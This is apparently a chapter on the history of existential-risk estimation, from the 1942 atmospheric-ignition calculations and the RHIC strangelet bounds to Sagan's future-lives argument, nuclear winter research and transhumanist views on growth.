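Jonas trusted nobody to weigh the probabilities of human extinction, but physicists had been trying since 1942. They asked a narrower question than his, whether one particular experiment might destroy the world, and tried to answer it by calculation. Existential-risk studies took from them the practice of estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

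### The bomb and the air

In 1942 a group of physicists at Berkeley, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, was studying whether an atomic bomb would work. Teller hoped that the heat of such a bomb could set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a tank of heavy hydrogen. He then asked whether the heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause another, the whole atmosphere would burn. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did the calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

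Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a fuller calculation in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Nitrogen fusion heats the surrounding air, but hot electrons radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent to the radiation. A fire can spread only if it gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists calculated the gains and losses at every temperature, and where they did not know a quantity, they chose the value most favourable to the fire. For instance, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comment Horgan reproduces, the margin was thinnest at tens of billions of degrees, where losses were only about 1.6 times gains. No bomb being considered at the time could heat the air that much.

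The report's closing paragraphs are less confident. They say that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and call further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor. Physicists later did that work. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes a 1979 study from the Livermore weapons laboratory which found that the oceans would ignite only if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

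### Three in a million

The famous number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 described a wartime dilemma that Compton had recounted to her. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the work went on. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

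In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge theoretical physicist Adrian Kent searched the 1946 report for a basis for the figure and found nothing from which anyone could derive a probability. The safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energies. Converting it to a probability of disaster would require knowing how likely the inputs were to be wrong, and by how much, which the report does not cover. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. He had already written in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

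Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck. If so, Compton regarded a three-in-a-million chance of ending the world as roughly the highest risk the bomb project could justify. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance equals about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed each day. It is not known whether Compton made this calculation.

In a sense, Bostrom sided with Compton in this dispute. His founding paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), calls the first atomic test the first man-made existential risk, although he accepted that it could not physically have ignited the atmosphere. He judges risk by the probability that people could reasonably assign with the knowledge they had. On that view, Bethe was right that the air would not ignite and could still have been wrong to call probabilities irrelevant, at least before he had done the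 calculations. But a subjective probability still needs reasons, and Bethe says that Compton never saw the calculations.

### The Moon as evidence

Bethe's (1946) second argument was that the elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, which are far hotter than the air around an exploding bomb. If those elements reacted quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have burned them up long ago. He called this evidence only supplementary, because our knowledge of the temperatures inside stars rests partly on theory.

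Physicists later applied the same reasoning to particle accelerators. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that in the 1970s some physicists at Berkeley wondered whether colliding nuclei might create an abnormal, denser form of matter that would swallow the Earth in seconds. A committee met behind closed doors and cleared the experiments in a one-page report in 1979. The laboratory later had no official record of the report. The worry became public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed a disaster scenario in *Scientific American*. He called it "not plausible", but the press took it up, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the affair.

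The scenario concerned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, become negative again and repeat the process until it had turned the Earth into a ball about a hundred metres across. Nobody has seen a strangelet, and theorists expect any stable ones to be positively charged and therefore harmless.

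Brookhaven commissioned a review from four physicists. In its revised form this is Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They relied chiefly on theory, but they also drew an upper limit from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ fast iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei in its surface. Most strangelets born this way would be moving too fast to come to rest intact, so Jaffe and colleagues cut the number by a factor of a million, to 10²². Had each collision carried a chance above 1 in 10²² of starting the disaster, the Moon should be gone. RHIC was to make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its total risk is at most

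2 × 10¹¹ / 10²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or 2 in 100 billion. The arithmetic is simple, but it assumes that iron is as good as gold for the purpose and that collisions at lower energy than RHIC's are good enough. Each assumption that one drops leaves fewer natural collisions to count.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, had found a more serious flaw in the lunar argument. On the Moon a moving nucleus hits a stationary one, so the debris flies on at almost the speed of light and probably breaks up. At RHIC two beams meet head on, and a strangelet could be left nearly motionless. They turned to the rare cases in which two cosmic rays collide head on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and a star that turned into strange matter would look something like a supernova. Since astronomers see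 only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, the chance per collision must be below about 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk over RHIC's life below 2 × 10⁻⁸.

| Evidence and assumption | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Limit times 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Moon; iron and lower energies suffice | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon; gold needed, lower energies suffice | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
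| Moon; iron suffices, RHIC's energy needed | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon; gold and RHIC's energy needed | none | none |
| Supernovae; gold and RHIC's energy needed | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

Even the supernova limit disappears if strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decay before a star can form around them. Jaffe and colleagues thought such loopholes were contrived, and said no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics.

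### Kent's objection

The last column of the table is Kent's contribution. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ sounds negligible, and is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. But the collider would put everybody at risk at once, and

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

Kent then asked whether the US government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and thought it clearly would not. Risk analysis usually assumes that people are averse to gambling and that losing everyone is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths, so a risk at the limit would be at least as unacceptable as 120 certain deaths. De Rújula, a member of the Dar team who led CERN's panel on the question, called multiplying the risk by the world's population "absurd", but Kent reports no argument from him for this view.

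The figure of 120 is an upper limit. The evidence is compatible with no risk at all, and Kent says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objected to physicists who had called the limits reassuring on their own, without the theory. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But if the risk were as high as their limit allows, one disaster would be expected in that time, which means about a 63 percent chance that the Earth would be destroyed. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error".

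Kent guessed at how four able physicists came to write this. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon should have suffered some 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival rules out near-certain disaster. But if the risk at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon survives with probability e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team improved its calculation tenfold, withdrew its reassuring remarks about the limits and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version.

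Kent based his own standard on British rules on nuclear waste, which do not accept more than a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing a handful of people. Scaled up to six billion people, that gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, before any allowance for future generations. Even the best lunar limit is about 2,000 times too high to meet it. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by impact, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that we do not let a factory kill people just because most of them would have died of something else. This seems right, though it is doubtful that any scientific argument is reliable to one part in 10¹⁵, as his own standard would require.

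### Posner's price for the human race

Kent counted deaths and left the benefits mostly aside. Posner, in his 2004 book, tried to put both in dollars. He took the annual chance of a strangelet disaster at RHIC as 1 in 10 million and the cost of human extinction as $600 trillion, which makes the expected cost

10⁻⁷ × $600 trillion = $60 million a year

He also had to assume a value for the physics, which has no market price. At a few hundred million dollars a year, the benefits exceeded the cost of building and running the collider by less than the expected cost of extinction.

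The $600 trillion is modest, at $100,000 for each person then alive, when US regulators were using several million dollars per life. The probability matters more. If we replace Posner's figure with the Brookhaven team's limit of 1 in 100,000 over ten years, the expected cost rises to $600 million a year and the collider is indefensible. With the same team's limit of 2 in 100 billion, the expected cost falls to about $1,200 a year, which is negligible. Posner's result depends on the probability he chose from a range that spans a factor of 500,000.

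The Harvard Crimson turned Posner's odds into 600 expected deaths and asked Harvard's experimental physicists whether the calculation was on target. They unanimously said no. His probability was lower than one of the limits physicists had published, but that does not justify it, because a limit is not an estimate. In his review *The Big One*, Parson (2007) found the book's general method thin and unevenly applied, though he agreed that the risks deserved more attention. He also reports that asteroid impacts cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, a figure based on counts of craters and tracked objects. Posner's odds give 600 a year for strangelets, which makes the two dangers look comparable, although the asteroid figure comes from observation and the strangelet figure from an assumption.

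### If the theory is wrong

Jaffe and colleagues also made a theoretical estimate. From the rate at which smaller clumps form in collisions, they put RHIC's chance of producing one representative dangerous strangelet at about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Nobody should believe such a number as it stands, because the chance that something is wrong with the model is vastly larger. The general rule is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster | argument sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster | argument flawed) × *P*(flawed)

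Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in a 2010 paper that when a calculated risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the result. Suppose that a calculation gives a risk of 10⁻¹⁵, that one such calculation in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in a million if this one does. The risk from a flawed calculation is then 10⁻¹⁰, which is 100,000 times the calculated risk. Physicists at Los Alamos made a serious error of this kind in 1954, when they expected a yield of about 6 megatons from a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

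The difficulty is in estimating the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) invented the "pencilet", a pencil that turns the universe into pencils if someone drops it fast enough. He assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that physicists are wrong about pencilets and a 1 in 10 chance that pencilets exist if they are. Multiplying by six billion people, he put the expected deaths in the millions, though the correct figure is 60,000. The 1 in 10 has no basis. If a refutation fails, we are left with whatever reason we already had to believe the claim, and for pencilets there was none. For strangelets there was a little, since serious theorists had proposed that strange matter might be stable. But for strangelets to be dangerous, several further expectations, including the one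 about electric charge, would also have to be wrong.

Our survival so far is poor evidence about some of these dangers. Even if most planets like ours had been destroyed, every observer would be on a surviving planet and would see a reassuring past. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem by using the date the Earth formed, which does not depend on our having survived since.

### A number that no outcome refutes

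RHIC started in 2000 and ran for about twenty-five years without destroying the Earth, but this is almost no evidence about which risk estimate was right. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 gave survival a probability of 0.99999 and an estimate of zero gave it a probability of 1, so the outcome favours the second by a factor of only 1.00001. The Ehrlichs had predicted a death toll for a particular decade, so by 1980 anyone could see that they were wrong, but a single uneventful run cannot contradict the claims that Compton and Posner made.

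This is partly a virtue. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely but worth preventing can only say so honestly with a probability, because a dated prophecy would misstate the belief. Such a number can also be criticized without waiting for any event. Kent found the errors in the collider papers by reading them, and astronomers or accelerator experiments could have undermined several of the inputs.

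Critics complain that the same protection covers numbers that have no basis. We can check a weather forecaster's "10 percent" against hundreds of days, but nobody will run hundreds of experiments that might end the world, so Compton's three in a million and Posner's one in ten million will never be tested. The overall odds of catastrophe that Rees and Ord published have the same weakness, and they cover far more than one machine. Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable limit before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess it. This would not make the probabilities any more testable, but it would stop people from choosing the limit after they have seen the estimate.

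## Carl Sagan's 500 trillion future lives

Kent multiplied the risk from the collider by the six billion people then alive and did not count future generations. The astronomer Carl Sagan had counted them twenty years earlier, in an article on nuclear war. Much of existential-risk studies' reasoning about how bad extinction would be goes back to that article and to the work of two other writers of the early 1980s, the journalist Jonathan Schell and the philosopher Derek Parfit.

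### Smoke over the cities

In 1983 Sagan and his colleagues Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack published *Nuclear winter* in *Science*. They adapted models of volcanic eruptions to work out how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. Black smoke high in the air absorbs sunlight, so the upper air warms while the ground cools and darkens. Nobody had seen this after the bomb tests of the 1950s and early 1960s, because the tests were spread over many years and took place over desert, tundra and coral, where little could burn.

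Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, explained the study to readers of *Foreign Affairs*. In the main case, 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner city and 230,000 of suburb. The inner cities supply 10 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and 1.1 percent of it rises as smoke, making about 13 million tons. The suburbs supply 1.5 grams per square centimetre, and 3.6 percent of it rises as smoke, making about 124 million tons. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects very roughly at 100 million tons. The main case exceeds that, but would fall just short if a third less suburban area burned.

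Above the threshold, average light could fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C, with recovery taking months to a few years. In the model, a war of only 100 megatons, under 1 percent of the arsenals, cut the light about as much if it set fire to the centres of 100 cities. But the team assumed in that case that 3.3 percent of the inner-city fuel became smoke, three times the share in the main case. The model also let smoke move up and down but not sideways. Sagan estimated that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent, which would still leave a catastrophe.

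A second group studied how the cold and dark would affect living things. Paul Ehrlich led it, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. Fifteen years after making his widely criticised population forecasts in *The Population Bomb*, he was helping to build the case that humanity could die out. Ehrlich et al. (1983), in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war*, concluded that the war could destroy the biological support of civilisation in the Northern Hemisphere. They wrote that the cold and dark might reach the Southern Hemisphere too, but that either way a large share of the Earth's species could die out, and the extinction of the human species "cannot be excluded".

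This claim is much more careful than Ehrlich's in 1968, when he ruled out every escape from famine. It concerns only what could happen after a war that governments could avoid. Ehrlich also had nineteen co-authors this time, including Sagan, and some forty biologists had met to examine the climate results. Sagan opened his own article by saying that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than others, a rule that Ehrlich's critics could have quoted against his 1968 book.

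### Ten million years of people

Some commentators had told Sagan that the difference between several hundred million deaths and everybody's death was only a factor of ten. He replied that this leaves out the people who would never be born. "If we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms", he wrote, he would count them. He supposed that humanity might last ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species, with a steady population and lifetimes of about a century:

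10,000,000 years / 100 years = 100,000 lifetimes

100,000 × 5,000,000,000 people = 500,000,000,000,000

Sagan did not state the population he assumed, but his figure of 500 trillion future lives requires five billion people, and about 4.7 billion were alive at the time. He added that the stakes of extinction were a million times greater than those of a war that killed hundreds of millions, which is correct if the war killed 500 million.

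Sagan's inputs are rough. Biologists usually estimate that a mammal species lasts about one million years, which would cut the total to 50 trillion. Assuming shorter lives would raise it, because Sagan counted people, not years lived. But no reasonable change brings the total close to the 4.7 billion who would have died in the war itself.

Besides future lives, Sagan listed culture, science and the lives of our ancestors among the things that extinction would undo. His policy advice depended only on the climate results. He argued that if somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads could set off the catastrophe, a large first strike would be suicide even if the other side never fired back, and both sides should cut their arsenals below that level.

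Schell had reached a similar view of extinction without any arithmetic. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a bestseller that Sagan noted some people had called disreputable, he described extinction as a "second death" that would come on top of the deaths of the living and take away all future generations. He was puzzled that extinction seems to happen to nobody, since the dead are gone and the unborn never arrive. He answered that the living suffer the loss in advance, because much of what they do, from raising children to making art, assumes that others will come after them. Here he drew on Hannah Arendt's idea of a common world that outlasts each generation. He also held that once we know a nuclear war might end humanity, we have no right to gamble on it, which is very close to Jonas's ban.

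Parfit gave the argument its most quoted form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater". In 1984 the first war would have left about 48 million survivors, perhaps as many people as lived three thousand years ago, and the Earth would stay habitable for another billion years or so. If that future were a day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

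The comparison holds only if the survivors of the first war recover, because otherwise that war would be almost as bad as the second. Parfit also thought that non-utilitarians could agree with him, since anyone who cares about the sciences, the arts or moral progress has reason to want them to continue.

Many philosophers reject Sagan's calculation because it counts people who would never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. Extinction would then be terrible for the billions who die but a loss to nobody else, so there would be no basis for Sagan's factor of a million.

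The best-known reply also comes from Parfit's book. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources and leave later generations poorer. Our policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two almost no one alive would have existed if we had conserved. None of these people can say we made them worse off. Most readers still think we did wrong, so an act can be wrong even if it makes no one worse off.

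This weakens the strict version of the person-affecting view, but it does not justify counting 500 trillion unlived lives as a loss. Someone can believe that any future people should live well without believing that it would be a loss if there were none. Counting those lives as a loss requires the further belief that each additional good life makes the world better, which gives us, other things being equal, a reason to have more children. Ehrlich would hardly have welcomed that conclusion, but he could have accepted Sagan's figure, because a population of one billion over fifty million years gives the same total as five billion over ten million.

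### The estimates leave the Earth

Jason Matheny, then a public-health researcher, brought Sagan's number into the new field. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) he quoted the passage from *Foreign Affairs* and turned the idea into a cost-effectiveness estimate. He assumed ten billion people for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, which makes 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life. If the chance of extinction by asteroid is one in a million per century, and $20 billion of defences would halve it, the expected gain is

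0.0000005 × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 8 billion years of life

or one for every $2.50. American health programmes often pay tens of thousands of dollars for the same benefit. With the lower natural risk that some collider physicists used, about 10⁻⁹ a year, the price would be $25, which is still very cheap.

Others had already extended the calculation to space settlement. In 2002 the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković estimated that each century of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives, and Bostrom soon based an argument on such losses. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), published in *Global Policy* in 2013, quotes Parfit's comparison and then calculates how many lives the future might hold.

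Bostrom bases his lowest figure on humanity staying on Earth, with a billion people alive for a billion years. For the next, he assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet that can support the same population for just as long, which gives 10³⁴ years of life in the part of the universe we could reach. For the highest, he assumes that most future minds will run on computers powered by stars, and gets 10⁵⁴ years of life. He equates this with 10⁷¹ computer operations, but he doesn't convert years to seconds. At his rate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for each brain, the total should be about 3 × 10⁷⁸.

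| Estimate | Future lives of 100 years | Expected lives gained by cutting extinction risk by one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan: 5 billion people, 10 million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 million |
| Matheny: 10 billion people, 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 million |
| Bostrom: Earth only, 1 billion people, 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| Bostrom: people on planets of other stars | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
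| Bostrom: minds on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

Using the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The arithmetic is correct, since a millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁸, and 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ is 10⁸, or 100 million.

For the other he takes the 10⁵² lives, gives them only a 1 percent chance of being the right figure, and considers a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He says that this would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. His own figures give

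10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰

So the printed result is ten billion times too small. The mistake works against his own argument, and correcting it doesn't change his conclusion that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. It is a little worrying that such a large error makes no difference, because it means the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed size of the future.

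Sagan had advised contemplating the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small". Bostrom's second calculation drops that condition, and critics object that tiny chances of vast value will then outweigh every other consideration. Bostrom had already illustrated this problem in a 2009 paper, *Pascal's Mugging*, in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Pascal thinks the promise almost certainly false, but the mugger can always raise the reward until the expected value favours paying. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom grants that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues, and leaves them aside.

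The calculation is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can tell whether an act changes the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, or in which direction. Bostrom writes that the effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, for better or worse, would almost certainly outweigh the direct good of saving them. If so, anyone who cannot judge the direction of that effect cannot use the calculation to decide whether to save a billion people.

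Ignoring small chances does not work well either. If a million people each cut the risk by one in 100 million, together they cut it by one percentage point, but a rule that ignores chances that small would miss the whole reduction. A better defence is that the case may not need tiny chances. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century are fairly typical among people who have studied it. If the risk is anything like that, a project that cuts it by a hundredth of a percentage point saves, in expectation, about 830,000 of the 8.3 billion people now alive, without counting anyone unborn. The dispute is then about the 10 to 20 percent estimate, which he admits relies heavily on subjective judgement.

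### Nuclear winter since 1983

Sagan's calculation is now used more to argue about other dangers than about nuclear war, partly because the evidence for extinction by nuclear winter has weakened. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts the history. Larger studies in the later 1980s moderated the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found catastrophic cooling. Edward Teller, who had once asked whether a bomb could ignite the air, called Sagan a "propagandizer" and said too much was uncertain. The subject received little attention after the Cold War ended, until university scientists revived it in 2007.

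In the newer models, soot that reaches the stratosphere stays there for more than a decade because no rain falls at that height to wash it out, so the cold lasts much longer than Sagan's team calculated. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite an estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that famine could kill over two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States. They also cite Jon Reisner and colleagues, who expect much less soot and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to handle other threats.

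Geography is one reason to expect survivors. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand a global catastrophe, suggests that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better, since most of the likely targets are in the north. If even a billion people survived and eventually recovered, Sagan's reasoning would weaken his case for focusing on nuclear war. Five billion deaths are a hundred-thousandth of 500 trillion, so by his calculation a war that humanity survived would matter far less than even a small risk of extinction.

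The main uncertainty is still the smoke. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did no modelling of its own but reviewed each step from the explosions to the harvests. It found that the amount of fuel in a modern city, the share that would burn, and the height the soot would reach are all poorly known. It also noted that many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's arsenals contain. The largest war it proposes for future studies involves 2,000 warheads, the upper end of Sagan's rough threshold.

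Ross points out that the scientists who expect less cooling tend to work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, while those who expect more tend to work at universities and civilian agencies. He plainly sides with the universities, and he is right that the laboratories have an interest in the answer. But scientists who want disarmament have one too, and neither interest is evidence of how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

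In 1983, Sagan expected ultraviolet light to rise by two to four times the normal amount once the smoke cleared, because the war would damage the ozone layer. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimate that a war between India and Pakistan would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer within 10 to 15 years, and up to 75,000 over a century. But they estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would reduce such deaths by about 8,500 in the first 15 years, because the smoke would shade people for so long. These figures exclude deaths from the war itself and from famine, and Xu and colleagues have not yet estimated the damage to crops and wildlife.

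Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 study, still thinks that deaths could approach the population of the planet, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the notice for a lecture he was to give at Stanford in October. He complains that no federal agency has set up a research programme in forty years. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) mentions that a United Nations scientific panel is now updating the assessment, and Ross expects its report in 2027.

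## The transhumanists, who expected both abundance and extinction

Sagan and Parfit explained why losing the future would be so bad, but they said little about what that future would be like. The founders of existential-risk studies had a more definite picture, much of it taken from the people who had argued against Ehrlich and the Club of Rome in the 1970s that growth could continue. Bostrom came to the subject as a transhumanist who expected technology to overcome scarcity and perhaps ageing. In 2002 he also wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

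### The case for going on growing

In 1976 Herman Kahn, a strategist who had written scenarios of nuclear war, and his colleagues at the Hudson Institute responded to forecasts of collapse with *The Next 200 Years*, which predicted that growth would continue well into the twenty-first century and then level off in worldwide affluence. Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* attributed the book as much to antagonism toward the limits-to-growth school as to its own vision. *Time* contrasted it with a new CIA report warning that a changing climate would bring crop failures and famine.

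In *Introduction to World Economic Development*, the opening of a sequel, Kahn thought the Earth could in principle carry ten times as many people as in the 1970s and produce one or two hundred times the output. In practice he expected population to settle at two or three times its size then and output at perhaps twenty or thirty times, which would make people about ten times richer on average. Given the 1979 population of about 4.4 billion, that implies a peak of roughly 9 to 13 billion, a range that includes the UN's current forecast of just over 10 billion. He thought social and cultural forces would slow growth long before shortages or pollution did.

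Kahn expected people to end up "numerous, rich, and in control of the forces of nature" unless they had bad luck or managed things badly. He did not rule out an overwhelming catastrophe, above all a large nuclear war. He still advised going ahead with growth, which he thought "probably safer" than trying to stop it early. He did not estimate the danger of either course, so this was only a judgement, but transhumanists later made a very similar one.

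Julian Simon, who won the bet against Ehrlich, went further in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). According to Econlib, he became famous for claiming that natural resources are practically infinite, that food supplies have grown at least as fast as population, and that the scarce resource is people with skills and imagination. Simon argued that the solutions people find to a shortage leave everyone better off than if it had never happened, so more people are a burden for a while but a benefit in the long run. "The brake is our lack of imagination", he wrote, as quoted by the free-market blog MasterResource. The enlarged 1996 edition, *The Ultimate Resource II*, has a chapter called "When Will We Run Out Of Oil? Never!"

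Simon defended the word "infinite" by saying that nobody can mark the boundary of our resources, since we might also use those beyond the Earth. But a stock of unknown size can still run out, and exponential growth in use exhausts even a huge stock fairly quickly, as with the chromium reserves. His argument is much stronger for the next few decades than for all time.

### The extropians

The extropians were a small, mostly Californian group of the late 1980s and 1990s who wanted to overcome ageing, low intelligence and confinement to one planet. Their word "extropy", coined as the opposite of entropy, stood for intelligence, energy, opportunity and growth. Max More, a philosopher born Max O'Connor, ran their Extropy Institute. The Observer (1995) profiled the group and described its T-shirts, its greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and a handshake that ended with both people reaching for the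 ceiling.

The transhumanists adopted almost all of Simon's economics. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, lists "Boundless Expansion" first among the group's values, says that resource limits "are not immutable", and attacks an "apocalyptic environmentalism which hallucinates catastrophe". He argues that growth needs no restraint because market prices encourage people to conserve, substitute and invent, and that settling space will add far more energy and materials. He includes *The Ultimate Resource* among ten books for newcomers and *The Resourceful Earth*, which Simon and Kahn edited, on a longer list. Simon also wrote or edited two of the five titles on economics and society in More (1997), *Extropian Principles reading list*.

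In *Superlongevity Without Overpopulation*, an essay he first wrote in 1996, More applied the economics to life extension. He feared that worries about crowding would lead to laws against research on ageing. He recalled some of Ehrlich's forecasts, such as an American life expectancy of 42 by 1980, and Ehrlich's lost bet with Simon. He also argued that population growth depends on how many children people have and hardly at all on how long they live. If people in one country live to 40 and have five children per family, while those in another live to 90 and have four, the second country will grow more slowly.

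This is correct if people live longer but still die. If people stopped dying, the population would grow without limit even at replacement fertility, though by a steady amount each year and not exponentially. With about 130 million births a year, as today, it would grow by 13 billion in a century. More also thought that demographers habitually overestimate growth. He quoted a medium UN projection in which population peaks at 9.3 billion around 2040. The UN now expects a later and higher peak.

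The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* rejects the environmental movement's "pessimistic assumption of scarcity and limits", citing as evidence a 79 percent rise in the economic value produced per unit of weight between 1977 and 1999. The figure seems to be for the United States, whose economy roughly doubled in those years, so the total weight must have kept rising. In the terms of Ehrlich and Holdren's equation, technology improved, but not as fast as consumption grew.

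One of the ten books on More's list, the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), predicted molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build things atom by atom. It promised cheap abundance but also warned that self-replicating machines might consume the living world. Bostrom's 2002 paper cited the book for both the danger and the possible defences, and ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the likeliest cause of sudden extinction. He had presented an earlier version in 2001 to a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded. So he could learn about extinction from the optimists themselves, because the more powerful they expected technology to be, the more damage it could do.

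### Bostrom on overpopulation

In 1998 Bostrom, then a doctoral student in London, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce. That July Bostrom drafted an answer to whether longer lives would worsen overpopulation and posted it on the extropians' mailing list. *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* (Lomeña, 2007) records a later discussion with both men about the movement's hopes.

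Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, is only partly a cornucopian. He calls crowding, poverty and depletion from too rapid growth "a very real problem", wants vigorous support for family planning, and agrees with environmentalists that things cannot go on as they are. He warns that if people kept using resources as they did then, serious shortages in the first half of the twenty-first century would force the world economy to contract and the population to fall drastically. This is very nearly the standard run of *The Limits to Growth*, but he draws the opposite conclusion and proposes to "push ahead as hard as we can" to clean industries, nanotechnology and space. He argues that pre-industrial methods could support only a few hundred million people in reasonable comfort, so going back would mean getting rid of nine-tenths of humanity.

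Bostrom later dated the shortages to around the middle of the century, left out the contraction and the fall in population, and wrote that the Club of Rome's predictions had consistently been wrong. He also asked people to press ahead intelligently instead of as hard as they could. Version 3.0 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* still includes the question about overpopulation. Pellissier, a transhumanist, suspected in *Do Transhumanists View Overpopulation as a Global Threat?* (2015) that many in the movement denied the problem because they did not want public fears to delay life extension.

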